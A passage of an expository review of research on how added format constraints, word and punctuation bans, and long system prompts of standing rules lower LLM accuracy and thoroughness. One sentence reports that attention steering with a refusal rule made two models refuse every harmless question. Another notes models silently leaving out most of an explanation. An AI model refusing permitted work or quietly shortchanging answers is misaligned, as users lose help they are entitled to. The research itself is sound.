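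A user may not care about this distinction, because a correct answer in the wrong form can be useless if other software has to read it. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which small models solved a substantial share of maths problems but, with a simple prompt, gave no answers that were both correct and readable in the required JSON form. A developer might fix the form with a few lines of code, but reformatting can't correct a wrong answer, such as 86 crabs when the right answer is 122.

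It therefore makes sense to score the substance and the constraints separately. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SciMIF*, do this for 2,527 science questions, after checking that the added constraints left the correct answer unchanged. They found only a weak link between answering correctly and meeting the constraints. The best of the eleven models they tested, GPT-5.2, met every constraint on about 66% of the questions.

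Even when the task and the constraint are scored separately, each can affect the score on the other. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment that combined 15 types of IFEval constraint with tasks from four standard tests: TriviaQA (general knowledge), MMLU (multiple-choice questions), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and CNN/DailyMail (news articles to summarise). The table gives task accuracy without and then with a constraint. The constrained prompts also had a prominent heading and a closing reminder, so the comparison includes any effect of those.

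| Test | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 88.8% → 88.9% | 92.2% → 91.5% | 91.1% → 90.7% |
| MMLU | 82.2% → 76.5% | 77.8% → 68.4% | 81.1% → 71.3% |
| GSM8K, one problem | 93.3% → 85.9% | 87.8% → 84.4% | 94.4% → 83.3% |

Scores barely fall on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, but they drop by 3 to 11 points on MMLU and GSM8K. Constraints might interfere with reasoning but not with recall. The pattern also fits the way the scoring programs extract answers. For TriviaQA, the program accepts the correct name anywhere in the text, so layout can't do much harm. For MMLU, it looks for the phrase "The answer is" followed by a letter, and otherwise takes the first capital letter from A to D. One of the 15 constraints requires the whole answer in capitals. If the program applies its rule literally, it would read "THE CORRECT ANSWER IS B" as C. Another constraint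 forbids capitals. These two constraints make up 13% of the prompts, enough to produce much of the MMLU loss. For GSM8K, the program takes the last number in the response, which could come from a required postscript.

Mittal's abstract cites a much larger loss, from 93% to 27% for o4-mini on GSM8K, but the first score is for one problem without a constraint and the second is for three problems in one prompt with a constraint. The extra problems may explain much of the difference. If the model had to get all three right and solved each with its single-problem accuracy of 85.9%, it would succeed 63% of the time. That is still far above 27%, but overload alone does not easily explain the gap, because o4-mini scored 53.7% with five problems and a constraint, twice its score with three. The experiment also capped each response at 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), including o4-mini's hidden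 reasoning, so some answers may have been cut off. Mittal gives no unconstrained score for the news summaries, so no loss can be calculated for them.

### Shorter and thinner answers

Many requests have no single right answer, but an added constraint can still make an explanation less thorough. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave models 40 requests such as "Explain gradient descent in simple terms" and "How do I write an effective research paper?" They then added a ban on something small. Six of the bans were on commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", and linking words such as "however". Two more combined the comma ban with a ban on colons or on lists.

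A second language model received the answers with and without the ban side by side, in random order, and rated each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness. The table shows the results with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Model | Average loss of comprehensiveness | Pairs in which the unconstrained answer rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.0% | 99.1% |
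| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% | 99.7% |

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the losses for the three open models were somewhat smaller, down to 14.2% for Mistral-7B, which is why the researchers report an overall range of 14–48%. They also repeated the experiment with three of the bans on MT-Bench, a standard set of 80 questions. Qwen2.5-7B lost 40.5% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 17.2%, although Llama's short maths answers showed no loss.

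The models mostly followed the bans. Llama-3.1-8B complied with most of them at least 92% of the time, but its answers shrank from 685 to 297 tokens when it had to avoid commas. GPT-4o mini's average answer fell from 472 to 216 words.

Some of these bans are hard to follow, since few people could write a page of English without "the". But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because banning semicolons lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 32.6%, about as much as banning "the". An ordinary explanation of gradient descent needs no semicolons, so a writer told to avoid them would change very little. The semicolon ban is therefore close to a self-evident constraint, yet GPT-4o mini's answers still received worse ratings with the ban in all 40 comparisons.

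### Is a shorter answer worse?

A judge that rates comprehensiveness will prefer the longer answer if it makes more points. But someone who asks for gradient descent "in simple terms" might prefer 297 tokens of plain prose to 685 tokens with headings and bullet points. The judge also rated usefulness, but the main losses reported are for comprehensiveness, and nobody checked whether the shorter answers contained more or fewer errors. The figures therefore show that the models cover less, which is a fault only if the user wanted the missing material.

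In the most extreme cases, the added constraint almost certainly spoiled the answer. In a smaller test with ten of the requests, Qwen2.5-7B's answers shrank to 9% of their usual length when it had to avoid commas. At that rate, a 400-word explanation becomes 36 words. The user had not asked for a shorter answer, and the model gave no warning that it had left most of the explanation out. Because this kind of omission breaks no stated requirement, a checker would not detect it as it would a missed word count.

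A judge can also miss the harm an added constraint does to an answer. GPT-4o mini found an average loss of 3.5% when it scored Llama-3.1-8B's answers one at a time, but 23.4% when it compared them in pairs. For the ban on lists, it found no loss with single scores and a 12.9% loss with paired comparisons. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that a short answer looks fine in isolation because each sentence is accurate and well formed, and the judge has no fuller version to compare it with.

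This is plausible, but the two methods measured different things. The single scores averaged informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, whereas the paired figure is for comprehensiveness alone. A shorter answer may lose depth and gain clarity, which would leave the average almost unchanged. Seeing two answers together may also lead a judge to exaggerate the difference. A fair comparison would use the same question for both methods. Until someone does that, the nearly sevenfold gap is probably an overestimate of how much single scoring misses. Paired comparison is still better for detecting missing content, because the judge can see what one answer leaves out.

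All four models are small by current standards and date from 2024. The study tested no recent flagship models, so it does not show whether they shorten their answers in the same way. Base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, showed no consistent loss under the same bans.

### What asking for JSON costs

Developers often need an answer in JSON or a similar format, which in principle changes only the presentation. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues studied how such formats affect performance, using deliberately simple forms with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. They found that format restrictions reduced accuracy on reasoning tasks, and stricter restrictions reduced it more.

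Lee and colleagues define the "format tax" as performance in free-form text minus performance in the required format. This measure counts gains as well as losses, so it avoids the selection problem in SustainScore. They tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and writing. In the three reasoning tests, asking for a format in the prompt lowered the average accuracy of each of the six open models, by between 0.9 points (OLMo-3.1-32B) and 6.6 points (Qwen3-8B). Out of 144 combinations of open model, test, format and method, 72 showed a statistically significant loss and four a significant gain.

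Scoring errors at first made the losses look larger than they were. On the maths problems, a program that extracted the final answer kept missing correct ones inside unfamiliar markup, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a language-model judge. They also checked whether markup was affecting the writing scores. When Qwen3-32B had to write in LaTeX, its quality score fell by 6.8 points from 56.7. The drop was 7.8 points when the judge saw the same text with the markup removed, so the text itself had become worse.

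Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did no worse on average when asked for a specific format. GPT-5.4 nano gained about 13 points on the logic puzzles when it had to use JSON, apparently because the format made it work through the clues more carefully. A format constraint can therefore help a model that would otherwise answer too quickly.

### Asking for a format and enforcing it

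A developer can ask for JSON in the prompt and can also enforce it with software that blocks any next token that would break the format. Lee and colleagues found that asking does most of the harm, lowering scores across the open models by 3.9 points on average, while enforcement lowered them by another 1.6. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion from tests of three models on 200 GSM8K problems. Asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly or even raised them, while enforcement lowered them by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

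The difficulty of the problems may explain part of the disagreement. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B without extended reasoning. A request for JSON lowered its score on competition maths by 9.1 points in Lee and colleagues' tests, but GSM8K consists of school arithmetic, which leaves less room for a loss. In both studies, the loss from enforcement seems to depend heavily on the model. Lee and colleagues recorded an even larger drop than Llama's when software enforced XML on GPT-5.4 nano, which lost 59 points on maths because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It did not have this problem with JSON, which suggests that its training had prepared it for that format.

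Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the harm from a format constraint depends on how much capacity a model has to spare. Requiring JSON did not significantly change the performance of any of Fan's four models on GSM8K, but it changed some models' performance a great deal on 100 hard competition problems. As a control, Fan used a detailed request for the same content in ordinary prose, which separates the effect of the format from the effect of a longer, more demanding prompt.

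| Model | Short prompt, free reasoning | Detailed request, in prose | Detailed request, in JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Fan found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 8 points from the extra detail and another 28 from JSON, although Lee and colleagues found that the same model lost nothing. Lee and colleagues asked only for the reasoning and the answer in JSON, while Fan also asked for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach and a verification of each step. Many of Haiku's answers were cut off at the length limit, and Fan attributes most of its loss to that. GPT-4o mini's loss of 28 points remained when Fan allowed four times the length.

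The idea of spare capacity fits the contrast between easy and hard problems, but it doesn't predict which models will lose accuracy. Sonnet and Haiku are equally accurate on the hard problems without the added constraint, but only Haiku's accuracy collapses with it. We can infer that Haiku has less spare capacity only from that collapse, which is what the theory should explain.

The room a format leaves for reasoning is a more concrete factor. On the same problems, GPT-4o mini scored 60% in free text in one run and 51% when it had to return valid JSON with no particular fields, a difference that could be chance. It scored 34% with the long form. When it had to submit its answer to a software tool, it wrote almost no reasoning and scored 10%. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that correct answers most often became wrong when the format made the response much shorter or much longer than usual.

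Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that resistance to format constraints does not carry over to word and punctuation bans, because GPT-4o mini answers poorly under such bans while some closed models resist format constraints. But GPT-4o mini was not one of those resistant models, and Fan's tests show that requiring JSON badly harms its answers. Supporting the claim would require a test that bans commas for a model that handles JSON well, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6.

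For the strongest models, any loss of accuracy looks small. Fan found that Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, when it had to use JSON. That is a net difference of seven problems out of 133, too few to establish how large the effect is. Fan also cites a causal analysis by Yuan and colleagues, who found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

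An added constraint can make answers less varied, which accuracy scores don't measure. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) reports on requests with many equally good answers, such as "Name a tree". Models already tend to choose the same one, usually oak. When they had to reply in a data format instead of prose, their answers became slightly more alike on average. Only six of the 44 models showed a detectable change individually, and all six moved towards the most common answer. The largest change was in the model that had given the most unusual answers in prose.

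## Why does an added constraint displace the task?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 40, 36 and 46 crabs and got 86 instead of 122, although the extra constraints did not change the sum. Researchers have looked for the cause of such failures in how a model distributes its attention while it writes, in its internal state before it starts writing, and in its training. Most of the evidence comes from small open models, because researchers can inspect and alter their internal workings.

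### Wrong answers and right answers in the wrong form

Any explanation has to account for more than one kind of failure. Qi and colleagues read 50 failed answers and found two main types: reasoning errors, such as the crab sum, and output specification errors, in which a correct solution breaks a requirement on the output. Models that reason at length often made specification errors on maths.

The original crab problem required the final answer to start with four hash signs. A model that finds the right total but leaves out the signs has missed an original constraint, much like a model that writes a blog post shorter than required.

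In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest why reasoning models might make this kind of mistake. When they told models to reason step by step before answering IFEval prompts, 13 out of 14 met fewer constraints. Llama-3-8B's score dropped from 75.2% to 59.0%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hardly changed. In the answers they read, reasoning helped with some demands, such as producing valid JSON or using the letter q six times. But models also planned their content carefully and then overran a word limit, or added an English translation to an answer that had to be entirely in another language. A model that reasons at length is therefore already prone to missing simple requirements, and distracting constraints may make this worse.

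### Attention to the constraint

A language model writes one token at a time. For each new token, it uses components called attention heads to draw on the earlier text, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. The weights in a head add up to 1, so more weight on one part of the text leaves less for the rest. Qi and colleagues used these weights to investigate whether constraints draw attention away from the task.

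Their constraint attention score starts with a single head at a single step. They find the smallest set of tokens that together hold half of the head's weight, and calculate what share of that set belongs to the constraints. They then divide this by the constraints' share of all the text so far. If *T* is the set of high-weight tokens, *S* the set of constraint tokens and *N* the total number of tokens so far, the head's score is

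(|*T* ∩ *S*| / |*T*|) ÷ (|*S*| / *N*).

Finally, they average the scores of all heads in the model's last four layers. Suppose 80 of a text's 400 tokens belong to constraints. If ten tokens hold half of a head's weight and four of them are constraint tokens, that head's score is 40% divided by 20%, or 2. A score of 1 means that constraint tokens make up the same share of the high-weight set as of the whole text.

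In seven models working on maths problems, failed answers had higher scores than successful ones at most steps. Scores rose as both kinds of answer went on, but they rose faster in failed answers, so the gap was widest near the end. Qi and colleagues suggest that too much attention to the constraints interferes with the model's reasoning.

This is a correlation, and the causation could run the other way. A model that runs out of material about the crabs before reaching 18 sentences might turn back to the constraints. Harder problems could also cause both the failure and the extra attention. The gap is also widest where the model usually writes its final answer, so specification errors may produce much of it without any disturbance to the reasoning.

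The score also tends to rise as the answer gets longer. If the answer in the example grows by another 400 tokens, the constraints fall from 20% to 10% of the text. If a head's high-weight set still has four constraint tokens out of ten, its score rises from 2 to 4, although the head handles the constraints as before. If failed answers are longer than successful ones, this could explain some of the gap.

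Li and colleagues found the opposite relationship. They measured the average attention weight on each constraint token, across all heads and layers, while the model wrote its answer. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this weight usually fell when the model reasoned first, and it fell more when reasoning made the answer worse than when reasoning improved it. Some of the fall is inevitable because the reasoning adds text that shares the same total weight. But this also happens when reasoning improves the answer, so it doesn't easily explain the larger fall when reasoning makes the answer worse.

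The two findings are compatible because Li and colleagues counted missed constraints, while Qi and colleagues counted unsolved tasks. If attention is limited, a model could miss a constraint by attending to it too little, or fail the task by attending to the constraint too much.

### What happens when researchers change the attention?

To show that attention causes failures, researchers have to change it and see whether the answers change. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) did this in *Spotlight Your Instructions*. Their method, SpotLight, lets the user mark part of the prompt. Whenever an attention head gives that part less than a tenth of its attention, SpotLight raises that share towards a tenth. Marking the constraints increased the share of IFEval prompts passed by 5 to 11 percentage points across the seven open models they tested.

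Those gains may be larger than a user would see. Venkateswaran and Contractor had a language model rewrite the prompts to separate the constraints from the task, and the scores without steering were unusually low. Llama-3.1-70B met only 57% of the constraints, compared with 90.7% when Qi and colleagues ran IFEval. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from offsetting a problem in the experiment's setup.

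Steering can also help with the task. When Venkateswaran and Contractor marked the relevant facts in multi-hop questions, Qwen2.5-7B answered 58% of the questions exactly right, up from 52%. This suggests that attention to the right material matters, although marking the facts also shows the model where to find the answer.

The best evidence that too much attention to a rule can displace the task comes from a side effect of PASTA, a method that reduces the weight of everything outside the marked text in selected attention heads. When Venkateswaran and Contractor used it with an instruction to refuse questions on harmful topics and answer all others, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B refused every harmless question in the test. This shows that a large, artificial shift in attention can displace the task, but not that a harmless sentence about layout does.

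Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, give a mathematical account of how this could happen. They treat the instruction and the rest of the prompt as competing sets of rules. Suppose *m* instruction rules and *k* other rules apply at some step, all with equal weight. Adding a boost *B* to the instruction's attention scores, from which the model computes its weights, gives each instruction rule a weight of

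*e*ᴮ / (*m e*ᴮ + *k*)

and each other rule a weight of 1 / (*m e*ᴮ + *k*). With two instruction rules, eight others and no boost, every rule has a weight of 10%. A boost of 2 raises each instruction rule to 32% and lowers each of the others to 4%. If one of those others is a fact the task needs, its weight may now be too small to affect the next step.

The theory also implies that a moderate attention boost can be harmless. In a small model trained to do logical inference, a boost of 2.5 lowered accuracy only from 99.6% to 99.3%. But Guardieiro and colleagues found that, on Llama-3-8B, SpotLight made answers less relevant to the question, whereas Venkateswaran and Contractor had reported that it preserved task performance. How much attention can be boosted without harm probably depends on the model and the prompt.

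These experiments mostly increase attention to instructions, so they don't directly test Qi and colleagues' explanation, which predicts that reducing attention to a self-evident constraint would help a model solve the task again.

Attention weight may also be an unreliable measure of influence. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined cases in which one model obeyed or broke a ban on a word. The balance of attention between the banned word and the "do not" was no different in the 624 failures than in the 1,876 successes. In the model's late layers, however, attention lowered the banned word's probability less in failures than in successes, while the feed-forward networks, the other main part of each layer, raised it more.

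To check that these layers mattered, the researchers used activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. Replacing the late-layer state with the state from a baseline run changed the probability of the banned word, which indicates that the instruction acts through those layers. The experiment covered only one model, and the failure it examined was a missed constraint rather than a spoiled task. Still, the attention weights alone would not have distinguished success from failure.

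### Does the model plan its answer before the first word?

Another possibility is that the damage happens before the model writes anything. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found that small bans make explanations less thorough, which they attribute to a "planning failure" in which the model can write a full answer without commas but plans a short one when it reads the ban.

They tested this with ten requests and two bans, one on commas and one on the word "the". They let three models answer freely, then asked them to rewrite their answers under a ban. The table shows the average length of the answers as a share of the unconstrained length.

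| Model | Ban in the original prompt | Free answer, then rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 52% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13% | 59% |

Qwen2.5-7B explained vaccines in 402 words without a ban and in 55 words when it had to avoid "the". Its rewritten version had 323 words and the same seven numbered steps as the unrestricted answer, so the ban did not make a long answer impossible. Qwen had more trouble avoiding commas, and some of its rewrites without them had fewer than five words.

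However, only the rewriting prompt included an instruction to keep the answer comprehensive. Adding that instruction to the original prompt with the comma ban might have been enough to produce a longer answer on the first attempt. Length is also a lenient measure, because a model that copied its first answer, commas included, would score 100%.

A sign of the short answer inside the model before it starts writing would be more direct evidence of planning. At each token, every layer of a model produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that later layers use. A linear probe multiplies those numbers by fixed weights and adds them up to predict something. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict the length of the answer. They used three versions of each of 40 requests, one with no ban, one with a ban on commas and one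 with a ban on "the".

They measured the predictions with R², which compares the probe's errors with those from guessing the average every time:

R² = 1 − Σ(*yᵢ* − *ŷᵢ*)² / Σ(*yᵢ* − *ȳ*)².

Here *yᵢ* is the actual length of an answer, *ŷᵢ* the predicted length and *ȳ* the average length. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than guessing the average, and a negative value means they are worse than that. At the best layer, R² was 0.51 for Mistral-7B, 0.75 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.93 for Qwen2.5-7B. The models that lost the most comprehensiveness also had the most predictable answer lengths, which Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues interpret as a sign of a more firmly fixed plan.

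A much simpler explanation could be that the probe recognises which ban, if any, is in the prompt. This would predict length fairly well, because answers are far shorter with a ban. If we use the average lengths under each ban from the rewriting experiment, and assume that lengths within each condition have a standard deviation of 15% of the usual length, a probe that recognised only the condition would have an R² of about 0.88 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama, close to the observed values. For Mistral it would be 0.71, above the observed 0.51. The R² for Qwen was already 0.77 at the first layer probed, which is early for a plan but not for detecting an extra sentence. A better test would train the probe only on prompts with the same ban.

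Dong and colleagues avoided part of this problem by predicting whether a model would meet the constraints in a cousin prompt. They trained probes on 400 prompts and tested them on 1,200 others, half of which the model had passed. They report AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen pass above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

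| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the hidden state | 0.757 | 0.759 |
| Model's stated confidence, from 0 to 9 | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| Perplexity (how unfamiliar the prompt is to the model) | 0.497 | 0.529 |

The hidden state contains information about whether the model will succeed that the model's stated confidence does not convey. But the probe ranks about one pair in four wrongly. It may also respond to hard types of constraint, such as writing entirely in capitals, without detecting a plan for the particular answer. Dong and colleagues suspect that distracting constraints make an answer harder to plan. Their probe results are consistent with that but don't test it.

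A ban can change an answer from its first words. Without a ban, Llama opened its explanation of gradient descent with a title in bold, but with one it began "Gradient descent is a way to find". On five requests, the probabilities that models gave to possible next tokens with and without a ban already differed considerably over the first three tokens and had almost nothing in common by the tenth. The early difference fits the idea of a plan, but the later one is little evidence for it, because any two answers that begin differently soon need different words.

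Stronger support comes from the finding that adding a ban on lists to the ban on commas made answers *more* comprehensive than the comma ban alone did in all four instruction-tuned models. With GPT-4o as the judge, the loss in comprehensiveness shrank from 42% to 27% for GPT-4o mini and from 71% to 51% for Qwen. The ban on lists ended with "Write only in flowing prose paragraphs", which tells the model what to write as well as what to avoid. If constraints did harm simply by drawing attention, a second one should have made the answers less comprehensive. But a model that lacked a plan for a long answer without commas would benefit from a description of one. The word "paragraphs" may also have acted as a request for more text.

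### What training contributes

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through instruction tuning, which trains it on requests paired with good answers. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues argue that this training causes answers to shrink. In their account, the model learns a few standard layouts with headings and lists, and when a ban blocks a character those layouts need, it can only give a minimal answer. They compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The table shows the change in comprehensiveness, as judged by GPT-4o.

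| Model family | All eight bans, base | All eight bans, tuned | Ban on "the", base | Ban on "the", tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −8% | −26% | −23% | −24% |
| Mistral-7B | −11% | −17% | −24% | −20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7% | −48% | +5% | −51% |

On average, every tuned model loses more than its base model. But under the ban on "the", the Llama and Mistral base models lose about as much as the tuned ones, though less consistently. The unconstrained answer was rated higher in 65% of pairs for the Llama base model and 98% for the tuned version. The Llama base model's average loss looks small partly because banning lists improved its answers. Only the Qwen family shows a clear difference between base and tuned models under every constraint.

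The comparison also leaves several differences uncontrolled. Without a ban, the base models' answers scored about 6 out of 10 and the tuned models' between 8 and 9, so the base models' scores had less room to fall. The two groups also received their prompts in different formats. Most importantly, a base model may ignore a ban, in which case there is no reason to expect a shorter answer. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report compliance rates for two tuned models but for none of the base models.

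Probes of two base models gave negative R² at every layer, which Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues take to confirm that tuning creates the plan. But these probes used 30 examples instead of 120, and the Qwen base model's answers averaged 156 words without a ban and 153 with one. With almost no difference in length to predict, a probe would do badly whether or not the model planned its answers.

The idea of standard layouts explains some of the results well. For example, Llama broke the ban on colons about a third of the time, often in headings such as "Step 1:". But the idea doesn't explain why banning semicolons, which these layouts hardly need, harmed GPT-4o mini's answers as much as banning "the" did. Perhaps tuned models have learned to answer any prompt containing "do not use" in a brief, plain style.

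To study later choices in training, Qi and colleagues compared models from the same families after fine-tuning on direct answers, fine-tuning on long written reasoning, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results instead of giving it answers to imitate. The table shows the models' SustainScores on maths.

| Family | Direct answers | Long reasoning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
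| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65.3% | 65.4% | 71.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90.3% | 88.8% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.8% | 92.2% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.2% | 75.2% | 88.0% |

Reinforcement learning ranks first in every family, though some of its leads are small enough to be due to chance. Qi and colleagues also conclude that training on long reasoning makes models more vulnerable. But this training makes a difference of at most 1.5 points in the Qwen2.5 families, and only the Llama model shows a large loss.

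Different organisations trained these models on different data, so the models differ in more than training method. Each model's SustainScore also covers a different set of problems. Without constraints, the 1.5B model trained on long reasoning solved 61.9% of the problems and the one trained on direct answers solved 33.1%, so the long-reasoning model's score probably includes many harder problems.

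A model can also get a high SustainScore by ignoring the constraints, because the measure doesn't check whether they are met. The 32B model trained with reinforcement learning has the highest score in the table but meets only 52.8% of the constraints in IFEval, compared with 87.4% for the model trained on direct answers. Added constraints may interfere less with the task when a model tends to ignore them. This can't be the whole explanation, since the 14B model trained with reinforcement learning meets 83.6% of IFEval constraints and still has a slightly higher SustainScore than related models.

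### Telling the explanations apart

Attention, planning and training could all contribute to the same failure. Training might teach a model to write briefly whenever a prompt contains a ban. That habit would show in the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and the model would carry it out through its attention and feed-forward components as it wrote. Different failures may also have different causes. An explanation that is short and plain from its first words looks planned. The crab solution was long and correct until the final addition, so interference during writing seems more likely there.

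The attention and planning explanations differ on when the damage happens, and an experiment on an open model could test them. The researcher would choose tasks that, over repeated runs, the model usually solves without added constraints but usually fails with self-evident ones. In one condition, the model would read the prompt normally, but software would lower its attention to the constraints during writing to the level found in successful answers. In another, attention would stay as it was, but the researcher would replace the hidden state at the end of the prompt with the one from the prompt without constraints. If only the first change restored correct answers, the interference would happen during writing, whereas if only the second did, the model's plan would be the more likely cause.

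The researcher would have to check that the answers still met the constraints, because cutting all attention to the constraints would be like deleting them from the prompt. Lowering attention to an irrelevant sentence of the same length would show whether the steering itself had any effect. If replacing the hidden state failed to restore the answers, the result would be harder to interpret, since the model could still draw on the constraints directly while writing.

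Testing the role of training requires a separate experiment, which would tune two copies of one base model on the same requests. One copy would be trained only on ordinary answers, and the other would also be trained on full-length answers written under varied harmless constraints. If narrow training causes the loss, the second copy's answers should lose less content when a user bans commas, even if its training never included that ban.

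## What happens in long prompts full of standing rules?

The prompts discussed so far have a task and a handful of constraints, but many products use much longer prompts. A system prompt is text that a developer puts before every user's request, often with dozens of rules on tone, layout and how to use software tools. Programmers who use coding agents keep similar rules in a project file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads at the start of each session.

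These rules have to cover every request that might arrive, so most of them are irrelevant to any one request. Suppose a coding assistant has these twelve:

1. If you change a function, update the comment that describes it.
2. After changing code, run only the tests for that part of the program, because the full set takes 20 minutes.
3. If you add a software library, list it in the settings file.
4. If you change how the program stores data, write a script to convert the old data.
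5. If you build a web page, use the company colours.
6. If you delete a file, ask first.
7. If you add an image, compress it.
8. If you edit a translation, update every language.
9. If you write release notes, use British spelling.
10. If you write a commit message, keep it under 72 characters.
11. If you add a setting, give it a default value.
12. If you write an error message, include an error code.

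A user then types, "Make the invoice function round to two decimal places." Only rules 1 and 2 apply. The assistant could round wrongly or miss one of those two rules. It could also act on one of the other ten rules, for example by writing a script to convert old invoices even though the way they are stored hasn't changed.

### Prompts from real agents

In *AGENTIF*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested models on long prompts with many standing rules. They collected the system prompts of 50 agents, 40 from GitHub and 10 from industrial use, and paired them with user requests that GPT-4o drafted and people rewrote. The 707 prompts average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints, compared with 36 words and 1.5 constraints in IFEval.

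None of the 15 models met every constraint in more than 27.2% of the prompts. GPT-4o met 58.5% of the individual constraints and fully satisfied 26.4% of the prompts. If its failures were independent, it would fully satisfy only about 0.2% of prompts with twelve constraints. The actual figure is higher because failures cluster here too, and because some prompts have few constraints.

Models did worst on rules about tools and on conditional rules, which apply only in certain circumstances, as all twelve in the example do. GPT-4o met 58.0% of the plainly stated constraints but only 35.1% of the conditional ones whose condition held, and no model got above 41.5% on those. To find out why, Qi and colleagues took the conditional rules that four models had broken, deleted the conditions so that the rules always applied, and ran the prompts again. The model now complied in more than 30% of cases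 and broke the rule again in the rest. They interpret the original failures in the cases where it now complied as failures to recognise that the condition held, but some may have another cause, since almost any change of wording turns a few failures into passes.

AgentIF scores a conditional rule only when its condition holds, so an assistant that wrote the unnecessary conversion script would lose no credit under rule 4. The test measures how often models miss rules that apply, but not how often they follow ones that don't apply.

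The models in AgentIF date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises a later test, AdvancedIF, in which experts wrote dialogues with up to 20 criteria each, some of them in system prompts. GPT-5 with reasoning met every criterion in 77.9% of the dialogues. The two tests use different prompts and scoring, so the difference between 27% on AgentIF and 78% on AdvancedIF does not measure progress.

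### More rules, longer text or irrelevant rules?

In AgentIF, success fell as prompts got longer and as the number of constraints rose. Models fully satisfied almost no prompts above 6,000 words. But a longer system prompt usually has more rules to meet, more text to read and more rules that don't apply, and each of these alone could lower the score. In the coding example, a new rule on naming functions would add a requirement whenever the assistant writes a function. Two pages of company history would add only text. A rule about video files would add a little text and one more condition for the assistant to rule out.

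Some experiments vary the number of items a model must track while keeping the text the same length. Kutomanov describes one by Wang and Sun, in which a model reads a stream of changing values and has to report the latest value of each item. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy fell from almost 100% with two items to below 5% with 46. Longer text also lowers accuracy when there is only one fact to find. In the NoLiMa test, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.3% in short texts to 69.7% in texts of 32,000 tokens. Both tests measure recall, however, and a model may recall a rule and still break it.

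Kutomanov's experiment uses very simple rules, each requiring the model to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. How often the rules apply therefore matters as well as how many there are. This suggests that ten rules that don't apply are less of a burden than ten that do, although the model had no other task for the rules to disrupt.

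To measure the effect of irrelevant rules directly, a researcher could give the assistant three versions of its file: rules 1 and 2 alone, the same two rules with ten that don't apply, and the same two with an equal amount of ordinary text. Any difference in results between the last two would come from the irrelevant rules, not length. AgentIF doesn't make this comparison, and in most tests that vary the number of rules, every rule applies.

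### How many rules can a model follow?

Adding rules lowers the chance of meeting all of them, even if no rule gets harder to follow. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o follows coding-style rules given one at a time. The model always included a licence notice, indented correctly and described its functions. It wrote comparisons in the required form 99.2% of the time, kept lines short enough 86.8% of the time and followed a rule on the length of variable names 79.4% of the time. If these rates held with all six rules together and failures were independent, it would meet all six 68% of the time.

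In practice each rule also becomes harder to keep. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve constraints, such as avoiding a letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. The average pass rate for a constraint in a prompt with *k* of them was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1),

so each addition lowered the rate by about 8% of its previous value. With eight constraints, models met about 41% of them individually but met all eight in only 5.7% of answers. GPT-5.5 did best, yet it too failed more than half the prompts with seven constraints. Many of these constraints are unusually hard, since models failed almost 30% of prompts with only one.

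*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) reports a similar decline when models had to follow multiple rules at once while solving school maths problems. The table shows the average share of rules they followed.

| Model | 1 rule | 5 rules | 16 rules | 20 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
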